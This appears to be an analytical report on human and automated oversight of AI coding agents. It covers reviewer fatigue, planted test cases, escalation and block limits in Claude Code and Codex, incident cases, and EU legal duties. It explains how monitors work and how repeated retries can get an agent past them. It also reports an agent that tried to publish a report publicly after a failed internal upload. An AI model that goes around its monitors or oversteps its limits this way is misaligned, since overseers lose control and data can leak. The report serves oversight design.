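The idea that people grow less watchful with time comes from the Second World War, when radar operators began missing aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In later experiments by Mackworth, Royal Air Force observers spent two hours watching a clock hand for jumps of two positions instead of one. They performed worse after half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

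Reviewing an agent's command differs from watching a clock hand in a vigilance experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments vanish, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A command waiting for approval also stays until the reviewer moves on.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for a decline in vigilance during real work. They analysed the mammograms of more than a million women, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks. Over 200 consecutive cases, the share of cancers that the experts found did not change. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

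The experts may have become more willing to call a case normal without getting better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. A similar shift was somewhat harmful in Norway, where detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by about 19%. Other explanations for the Norwegian results are possible, such as radiologists postponing difficult cases. If reviewers of agents became more willing to approve actions, they would save time on harmless ones but could miss harm that is hard to see.

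These results differ sharply from the fall in refusals late in Anthropic's tester sessions. The testers answered prompts that interrupted a coding task they had no stake in, while the mammogram readers were experts doing their own job. Nobody has tested which difference matters, but the comparison suggests that fatigue depends on how a company organises the work as well as on how many cases people read.

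### Skills that reviewers stop practising

Reviewers' skills can also decline over months. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves people with the rare, difficult parts and takes away the practice they need to do them. They therefore need more training than before.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents. A developer who approves an agent's database commands but no longer writes any may gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad one, and newcomers may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that companies may treat approvals as evidence of good work when they train agents. If the reviewers were tired, training would then reward plans that are easy to skim and sound confident.

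Much of their evidence concerns people who hand their own work, such as writing or coding, to AI. It gives good reason to expect reviewers to lose skill too, but does not show how quickly, or how many more harmful actions would get through. The proposed remedies are regular practice without AI, retraining, and moving people between assisted and unassisted work. All three take time from review now to protect its quality later.

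### A model in which more review causes more harm

Turan's penalty calculation, which favoured referring almost everything to a person, took no account of a reviewer who tires. In a second calculation, Turan assumed that the reviewer becomes less reliable as the number of referred actions grows:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, ℓ is the number of actions they have reviewed and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25 actions. The chance then falls by 2 percentage points with each action, reaching 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

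Turan applied this to 125 actions, 83 of which he had judged to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the less clear-cut actions for risk. Those that scored below the threshold ran, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Share of actions referred at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions that got through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was referred |
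| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Harm is lowest when the reviewer receives an intermediate number of actions, because referring too few lets dangerous ones run without review and referring too many exhausts the reviewer before the later ones arrive. Turan also simulates deliberate overloading of the reviewer and finds that referring fewer routine actions makes this overloading harder.

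This study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and the mammogram readers did not get worse at finding cancers across 200 cases. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to predict a real team's performance or decide what share of actions it should review.

The model also leaves out the safer option of blocking actions once the reviewer reaches capacity. Its software can only run an action or refer it, and the reviewer never stops. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 stopped after 25 actions and the software blocked the rest, no dangerous referred action would run. Many legitimate actions would have to wait, but the company would not have to choose between exhausting the reviewer and letting actions run unread.

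### Assigning cases to a tiring reviewer

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible response called FALCON. It considers both the case and how many cases the person has already judged, whereas ordinary deferral methods treat the hundredth case of the day like the first. FALCON might give a hard case to a fresh expert but leave an equally hard one to the machine late in the session. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer and a penalty if the person's share of the work falls outside a set range.

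In the simulated sessions, the expert's accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then declined. In one set of tests, it started between 70% and 90%, peaked between 80% and 100%, and could eventually fall to between 40% and 50%. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods, no matter how the work was divided between the person and the machine. It also handled fatigue patterns that were absent from its training.

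But those patterns all had the same general shape, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that people recover overnight but not during a session. The simulated expert also made errors at random, regardless of how hard the image was. Before using such a method for agents, a company would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes. If the company assumed a decline that did not occur, the system would take cases away from reviewers who could still judge them well.

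### Planted test cases

Airports measure their baggage screeners' performance with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system inserts pre-recorded images of bombs, guns or knives into the X-ray images of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system tells them it was a test. This gives screeners regular feedback, which they couldn't get from real threats because those are too rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, add that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

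The tests may also make people better at finding real targets. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback, the students found more of the targets in the other displays without raising more false alarms. Giving the tests in one block or at random intervals made no significant difference. In a further experiment, the benefit appeared to come from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

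Professional screeners responded similarly. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that a set of bags with many banned items improved their detection, and that the improvement lasted when such items became rare again.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

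The choice of test cases also affects what reviewers learn to spot. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. People had learned to look for the features of the targets they were shown. So if a company plants only destructive deletions, its reviewers may get better at spotting deletions but not leaks.

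In the running example, planting ten harmful actions among the 109 flags would raise the harmful share from 8% to 16% and use about 9% of the reviewer's time. Planting five among 100 audited actions would raise the share from almost zero to nearly 5% and help measure the auditor's catch rate, which the company needs to correct the 3/n bound. The estimate takes time to become precise. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted actions, the measured rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The software must also prevent a planted action from running if the reviewer approves it.

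### Time per case and workload caps

A company can also watch for warning signs in ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

These signs are ambiguous, because a reviewer who spends less time on each command may have become careless or may have learned where to look. The mammogram readers, for example, sped up during a session without missing more cancers. Planted cases can help to distinguish the two. Targets for review time would also encourage reviewers to leave a window open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for purposes other than better oversight.

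Workload caps are a more direct protection, but there is little evidence on where to set them. Rules require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. Yet in a study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose when to rest detected as many test threats as those on the usual 20-minute shifts. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast-screening experts choose how long their sessions last. Letting reviewers of AI agents choose their own breaks also seems a sensible starting point, provided the company does not reward them for the number of cases they clear.

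A cap on the number of cases must also allow for busy days. In Deng's online payment data, people had to review 24% of payments on average, but a team with capacity for 30% would have been overloaded on about 9% of the simulated days. For card payments the average was 46%, and in the busiest periods people had to review every payment. A company that plans for the average will regularly have more cases than its reviewers can handle, and on those days whether an unreviewed action runs will depend on the default for unread flags.

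## Escalation and override steps in deployed systems

Before a dispute arises, a company has to decide what happens by default when a flag goes unread. It also has to decide who is told about a blocked action, what that person may do about it, and when the software stops the agent altogether. Claude Code and Codex handle the same dispute differently.

### A force-push in Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up the repo", and the agent tries to force-push a branch, which can erase colleagues' work from the shared copy. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, Claude Code first checks the command against written rules. A deny rule in the organisation's managed settings blocks the force-push, and an ask rule leaves the decision to the developer.

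A narrow allow rule also takes effect before the monitor checks the command. A developer who lets one script run without a prompt may not have thought of every option the script accepts, including destructive ones. An optional setting suspends these rules and sends every shell command to the monitor, which adds a short wait to each one.

If no written rule settles the matter, the monitor applies four levels of instruction in order:

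1. Hard denials block the action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data outside the organisation.
2. Soft denials block it unless something at the next two levels lifts the block. Force-pushes and production deployments are on this list.
3. Exceptions, which the documentation calls allow rules, lift a matching soft denial.
4. An explicit request from the user lifts any soft denial that remains.

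The request "Clean up the repo" does not meet the fourth condition. The built-in rule on force-pushes requires the user to have named both the destructive operation and its target, and this request names neither. Most ways of tidying a repository overwrite nothing, so the request is weak evidence that the user wants a force-push. "Force-push this branch" names both the operation and the target, which leaves the monitor little to infer, but it doesn't prove that the user knows whose work will be lost.

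The monitor is a language model reading rules written in prose, so it can still misapply them, as it did with "Clean up the PR" in Anthropic's test.

The third level lets a developer override a soft denial set by their own organisation. For example, if administrators add one against editing production infrastructure files outside the review process, a developer's personal exception for such edits takes precedence and the edit goes ahead. A developer can also switch off the built-in hard denial in their personal settings, but cannot remove one supplied by the organisation. A deny rule in managed settings avoids both problems because the software applies it before the action reaches the monitor.

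Users can also create a block in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push until I review", the monitor blocks pushes, and the agent cannot lift the block by concluding that the review has happened. But the monitor has to find that message in the conversation at every check, so the block can be lost if the software condenses a long session and removes the message. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

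After the monitor blocks an action, the developer can state their intention in a new message, or pick the action from a list of recent denials and retry it with manual approval. For a shell command, the list shows the agent's description instead of the command itself. In most sessions, the only reason listed for the block is the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier". A developer who approves an action without opening the full transcript is therefore relying on the agent's own account of it, which is poor evidence for overruling a monitor.

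### The same dispute in Codex

A force-push needs network access, which Codex turns off by default, so the agent has to ask to leave its sandbox. If the user has turned on Auto-review, an automated monitor, the request goes there. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Auto-review refuses any action it rates as a critical risk. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has authorised it clearly enough and no deny rule matches. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead where policy permits. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, so some details may have changed.

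After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It must either continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. This instruction is needed because an agent that cannot do something one way may try a worse way. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the monitor blocked the attempt.

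When Auto-review refuses an action in OpenAI's Codex, a user who disagrees can open a list of up to ten recent refusals and approve one. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context, and Auto-review can still refuse it. Approving one force-push therefore does not authorise the next.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User asks for the exact action in a message | Lifts a soft denial but not a hard one | Can authorise a high-risk action but not a critical one |
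| User approves a blocked action from the list | Retry with manual approval | One retry, which the monitor judges again |
| User takes over from the monitor | Switches to manual mode | Becomes the reviewer, unless an administrator forbids it |
| Organisation's firmest limit | Deny rules in managed settings | Requirements that users cannot override |

A Claude Code user can release almost any blocked action that no deny rule covers, if necessary by leaving auto mode. A Codex administrator can restrict who may review requests and so leave that decision to the monitor. OpenAI (2026) describes a related restriction on its own staff, whose settings confine Codex to sandboxed modes. The stricter arrangement protects against careless or misled users, but a user with a legitimate and urgent need has to find an administrator.

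### Stopping after repeated refusals

If its errors were independent, a monitor that misses 17% of overreaching actions would stop three attempts in a row 57% of the time and twenty in a row only 2% of the time. The real figures are probably higher, because repeated attempts resemble each other and the monitor will often judge them alike. But Yang and colleagues found that verdicts changed even when a monitor judged the same action again. An agent that keeps trying is therefore more likely to succeed eventually, even if it isn't trying to evade the monitor. Trębacz and colleagues give this kind of gaming as a reason to stop the agent automatically after repeated refusals.

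Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total continues through the session. Users cannot change either limit. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, counting only within one turn (the agent's work in response to a single message).

Claude Code's longer limit counts total refusals, while Codex's depends on the rate of refusals. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic measured, 5,000 harmless actions would produce about twenty false alarms, so a very long session could reach Claude Code's limit even if every action were harmless. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex's Auto-review refused about 1% of requests, so its limit of ten refusals in 50 reviews is about twenty times the usual rate. However, refusals spread over several turns add up in Claude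 Code but not in Codex.

Reaching a limit on blocked actions shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the user's systems. For example, if the monitor hasn't been told that an address belongs to the company, it may block every attempt to send data there. An agent that persists with a harmful plan is also blocked repeatedly.

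### Handing the dispute to the person

When Claude Code reaches a limit, it asks the user to decide on disputed actions. In Anthropic's tests, however, people did worse than the monitor and approved most of the dangerous commands it blocked. Approving the prompt also returns the session to automated monitoring, so a user who wants to get on with their work has a good reason to say yes.

Users who reach this prompt may do better than those testers, who did not know that a monitor had objected. A user in auto mode sees few prompts, and this one follows a series of blocks on their own project. In Yan's experiment, though, people who saw only flagged actions still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions.

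Asking the user makes sense when the dispute is about what they wanted, but is harder to defend when the dispute is about a command's effects. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether the fallback excludes hard denials. If it doesn't, repeated refusals could lead to a prompt asking the user to approve an action that none of their messages could have unblocked. A deny rule would prevent this.

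Codex ends the turn instead, and the user has to decide what to tell the agent next. This may suit what people are good at, since Claude Code users push back on plans far more often than on single commands. But a long task then stops completely, perhaps overnight, over what may be a false alarm. Only an experiment could show which method lets through less harm.

### When nobody answers

A request for approval is useful only if someone answers it before the action has to run or lapse. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes comparing the expected wait with the action's reversibility window, the time in which someone could still undo it without the cost growing. The average wait in the queue is

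W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number each can handle per hour, and P is the chance that a request has to wait at all. With one reviewer, P is λ ÷ μ.

Suppose one reviewer needs three minutes per request on average and can therefore handle 20 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Average wait before review |
| --- | --- |
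| 10 | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 57 minutes |

In Besanson's worked example, an agent wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and a manager has 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. If nobody answers, the software refuses the order. With a single reviewer, the average request would already miss that limit at 16 an hour. (The formula assumes that requests stay in the queue until someone reads them. Once the software starts to refuse late ones, the queue gets shorter, but only because some requests never get a review.)

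Approving requests by default when reviewers don't respond in time would keep the work moving, but it would remove the check when reviewers were busiest. A malfunctioning agent that sent a burst of requests would get more of them approved simply because there were too many to review. Besanson argues that human oversight then has no effect under load, and requires the system to refuse a request whenever nobody can respond in time.

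The same comparison can justify running an action before anyone reviews it, if the action is easy to undo. If an agent moves files to a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days, and someone reviews every move within a day, a mistaken move does little damage. An action that nobody can undo has no such window, so the software has to hold it until someone answers. Refusing an action can also do harm, as it did in the Philadelphia drug-alert trial, where patients' treatment was delayed.

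Codex blocks an action if its monitor, Auto-review, times out, and tells the agent that a time-out alone is not proof of danger. Claude Code also blocks an action when its monitor fails to produce a verdict, but it leaves these denials out of its list of recent denials, so a user who checks only that list will not see them.

When Claude Code runs unattended, reaching the limit of three or twenty blocks does not end the run. The blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working and can propose others. Each new proposal is another chance for the monitor to allow a harmful action by mistake, and the block limit does not cap the number of attempts. The case for deny rules and a sandbox is therefore strongest in these runs.

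Besanson tested the design only on a simulated purchasing task. The simulation shows that the rules work as written when the software can check them exactly, but it does not show how quickly real managers answer or how well they judge.

### Second reviewers and supervisors

In both products, a disputed action normally goes back to the person who gave the agent its task. A company could instead require a colleague or supervisor to agree before anyone releases a flagged action.

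In the running example, the careful reviewer wrongly clears 1.8 of the 9 harmful actions that the monitor flags. If a second reviewer of equal skill also had to clear each action, only 0.36 would run if the two reviewers' errors were independent, or about 0.9 at an assumed error correlation of 0.4. But the first reviewer clears nearly all of the 109 flags, so the second would have to read 97 of them. That would almost double the work, and up to five more harmless actions would stay blocked. A second review is therefore easier to justify for a small group of irreversible actions than for every release.

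The evidence on whether a second person helps is limited and indirect. Working in pairs did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator, and Allegheny's figures combine the effects of supervisor approval and the scoring tool. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved an action may rely on that approval, so a company should have the two decide separately.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight often needs several layers. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects errors in individual reports, a system designer checks whether performance is declining over many cases, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. Each layer needs different information, and the organisation has to assign the tasks explicitly. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without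 giving them the means to do so. For example, a supervisor who sees only a one-line request and an "approve" button lacks the means to prevent harm.

The second approval on a code change may come from an automated reviewer instead of a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let its automated reviewer approve proposed code changes and choose which files it may approve. New changes cancel its approval, as they would cancel a person's. Claude Code's monitor is stricter by default and blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. A company that wants a person to review a change has to require human approval in its rules, because requiring one approval no longer guarantees human review.

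### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a gun-detection system mistook a 16-year-old's bag of Doritos for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Two groups of people checked the image before the police arrived. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff at Omnilert, which makes the system, thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school system. The school system's security staff then reviewed it and cancelled the alert.

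The alert had also gone to the school's principal. It was sent at 7:04 pm and cancelled within two minutes, according to a school system timeline published by The Baltimore Banner. KRDO reported that the principal did not immediately realise that the security staff had cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student.

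The reviewers quickly reached the right verdict, but their authority to cancel the alert did not cover everyone who had received it and could act on it. The message also became more certain as people passed it on. The system had detected a possible weapon, but by the time the police responded, the report was of a person with a weapon.

The school system first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that it expects administrators to work directly with central security staff. It promised to remind staff of the procedure in annual training. Training may help, but a principal who believes someone has a gun has good reason to call the police at once. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Its security director says the system has had no false alarms there, so a false alarm has not yet tested this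 arrangement.

A company whose monitor sends a flag to a user, a manager and a security team at once could have the same problem. It should make sure a cancellation reaches everyone who received the flag, or let only one of them act on the flag.

### A flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the other case, people agreed that something was wrong but decided not to escalate it. The monitor checked what users wrote to a chatbot, not what an agent did. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

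In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it refers a user to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that management made the decision not to alert the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

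Judging whether OpenAI's threshold was too high would require knowing how many similar accounts it reviewed and how many belonged to people who never hurt anyone. This case alone is not enough, because it is known because of the shooting, and nobody can tell whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. A lower threshold would send the police to more people who never hurt anyone, and the Baltimore County case shows how badly such a visit can go.

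The case shows that a correct flag and human review are not enough if the reviewers cannot escalate. It also shows the limits of a single yes-or-no decision, since banning the account stopped the immediate misuse but also ended one source of evidence about whether the danger was growing. When reviewers disagree this much, a company could seek an outside opinion or set a date to review the case again. It is impossible to say whether either step would have changed the outcome here.

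### Written reasons and logs

The simplest way to make someone justify an override is to ask for a written reason, but requiring a response to a drug alert brought no improvement in the first trial by Strom and colleagues. People who type a reason many times a day may also settle on a phrase that is always accepted.

A reason for overriding the monitor is more useful if it includes a checkable fact that the monitor didn't have. In Claude Code, the monitor reads the user's next message when the agent tries again, so a reason given there can change the verdict as well as explain the override.

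A company can use logs to look for patterns in these decisions. Codex can record each approval or refusal and whether it came from a user or a configured rule. OpenAI also tracks how often users override Auto-review. When a security alert reports unusual behaviour by Codex within OpenAI, an AI system reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The team therefore starts from another machine's account of the dispute and may accept it too readily.

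Codex does not export these logs unless the customer turns the feature on, and even then it leaves out the text of users' requests by default. There are good privacy reasons to omit it, since requests can contain source code and personal data. But without the request, an auditor who sees that a user approved a deletion will struggle to judge whether the monitor or the user was right. OpenAI includes the requests in its own internal logs.

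Besanson proposes checking logs automatically against the written rules. For each action, a program would determine which rules applied, whether the software checked them at the right point, whether it responded as the rules require, and on whose authority the agent acted. This check could find a release that nobody had the authority to approve, but not a mistaken release that followed every rule, so the company also has to record what happened after the action ran.

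The agent must not be able to change the record. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's computer, where the agent also works, and by default its monitor blocks the agent from writing to them.

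## Legal duties and responsibility for the final decision

A log can show who released an action, but whether that person should have had the power to release it and who is responsible for any damage are partly legal questions. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about individuals. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, so applying them to a monitor that blocks a coding agent takes some interpretation.

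### What the AI Act gives the overseer

The AI Act's main provision on oversight covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about any particular design.

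Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system has a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee whose manager punished every override would arguably lack that authority, even if they were technically able to override the system.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads these provisions as requiring a person who can actually override a decision, not just someone who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that this ability is hard to verify. A regulator can check that a company appointed an overseer and ran a training course, but neither fact is good evidence that the overseer would catch an error.

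The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can do some of its worst damage in those areas, so the exception may remove much of the protection.

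### Which systems the duties cover, and when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. *Annex III* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the uses, which include biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers the products, which include medical devices, lifts and toys.

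No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law published on 24 July, according to a timeline by the think tank FPF (2026). The new dates are in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

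| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

The amending law attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. It did not reword Article 14. It requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which regulated products can be exempt from parts of the Act because other EU law protects people equally well. Article 14 is among the provisions the Commission may limit. The law also moves machinery to separate rules.

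A general-purpose coding agent is on neither list, but a company's use of it can make it high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final decision. The system counts as high-risk even though people make that decision. Bauer notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person added to the process cannot in fact overturn its output.

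A monitor could itself be high-risk if it protects critical infrastructure. The Act covers safety components in the management of water, gas, electricity, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one meant to reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A monitor that stops an agent from opening the wrong valve at a waterworks would probably qualify, while one that stops a force-push in an ordinary code project would not. Recital 55 of the Act also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which may exclude monitors that only prevent data leaks.

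### Whether the AI Act forbids a binding block

Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants is about to send 200 rejection letters. Its monitor blocks them because the list looks wrong, but the recruiter wants them sent anyway. If the agent is the high-risk system, Article 14 gives the recruiter the power to refuse, reverse or stop its output, but not to make it act. The recruiter can still send the letters by hand. On this reading, the block is lawful even if the recruiter cannot lift it.

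The waterworks is a harder case because the monitor itself is high-risk, so its block is an output that somebody must be able to override. The same could be true of the recruitment monitor if its supplier sells it as part of the agent. But Article 14 gives this power only to the people the company assigns to oversight. The waterworks could therefore let a duty manager lift the block but not a shift engineer. A block that nobody could lift would be much harder to defend, although a supplier might argue that an override would be inappropriate for some blocks, such as a limit on chlorine levels.

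Courts have not had to choose between these readings because the duties do not apply yet. The text offers little support for the idea that every reviewer must be able to release every blocked action.

### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

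The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 makes it much less likely that a company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the decision was the lender's.

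The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender was treated as having made a decision. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, could then have withheld its reasoning, and the lender could not have supplied it because it didn't know how the score worked.

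The judgment set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and it concerned two separate organisations. When one company both produces the score and makes the decision, the dispute is about whether the employee's involvement is meaningful enough that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the EU's data protection supervisor, takes the strict view that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The guide does not offer a legal interpretation, but its practical advice is sound given how readily reviewers defer to scores. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the company should treat the system as if it were running on its own.

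Most of a coding agent's actions fall outside Article 22, because actions such as deleting a branch do not significantly affect any individual. Article 22 can apply when an agent handles people's affairs. Suppose an agent proposes to pay an insurance claim, the monitor blocks the payment because of a high suspicion score, and staff uphold nearly every such block, so the claimant loses the money because of the score. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, Article 22 would probably still apply despite the human review, because the reviewers almost always agree with the monitor. The insurer would then need one of the exceptions and, in most cases, a person who could reconsider the refusal. This limits the monitor's final say, but the right belongs to the claimant and gives no extra authority to a reviewer who disagrees with the monitor.

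### Reasons for human authority other than accuracy

Accountability is one reason to give a person the final say, even if a monitor is more accurate than any reviewer. A person can explain a decision under questioning and lose their job over a bad one, while a monitor can do neither in any sense that matters to someone harmed by the decision. This is a good argument for making some person answerable, but that person need not judge each action. For example, a manager who decided that a monitor's block on data transfers would be final can answer for that decision.

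A second reason is that people should be able to contest decisions that affect them. Green describes the principle that governments should respond to individual circumstances, which an algorithm with fixed rules cannot do when a case is new. Suppose a flood forces someone to move, and a monitor blocks their insurance payment because their address has just changed. The claimant needs to reach someone who can take the flood into account. A language model may also understand the explanation, but this does not help the claimant if the company has given it no authority to depart from the policy. A human must therefore be able to release the blocked action, though this usually does not need to happen within seconds.

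The argument from control concerns failures that accuracy tests have not revealed. If the agent and the monitor share a flaw, or an attacker has compromised both, past error rates provide little assurance. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

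Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument in October, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He compared an advanced model to any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

Both positions are about stopping an AI system, and neither implies that any user should be able to release what a monitor has blocked. If anything, the comparison with insiders suggests limiting who can release a blocked action, because a careful company also limits what a single human insider can approve. The power to stop a system is also easier to defend than the power to release a blocked action, since a wrongful stop usually causes only a delay.

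### Blame without control

Critics argue that human oversight can make people formally accountable for decisions they have no power to change. Green's survey of 41 policies, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, includes a Washington State law that lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if the decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green argues that such a condition makes a controversial tool look acceptable without fixing it. If people cannot provide the review that the law assumes, the condition becomes a loophole, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who had the final say.

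Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is part of a proposal to make institutions, rather than reviewers of individual cases, responsible for oversight. An agency would also have to justify its choice of algorithm in writing, and the public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A company deploying agents has no electorate, but it could demand the same evidence from the team that proposes a deployment. A team that relies on developers to approve every command would have to show how many harmful commands they catch.

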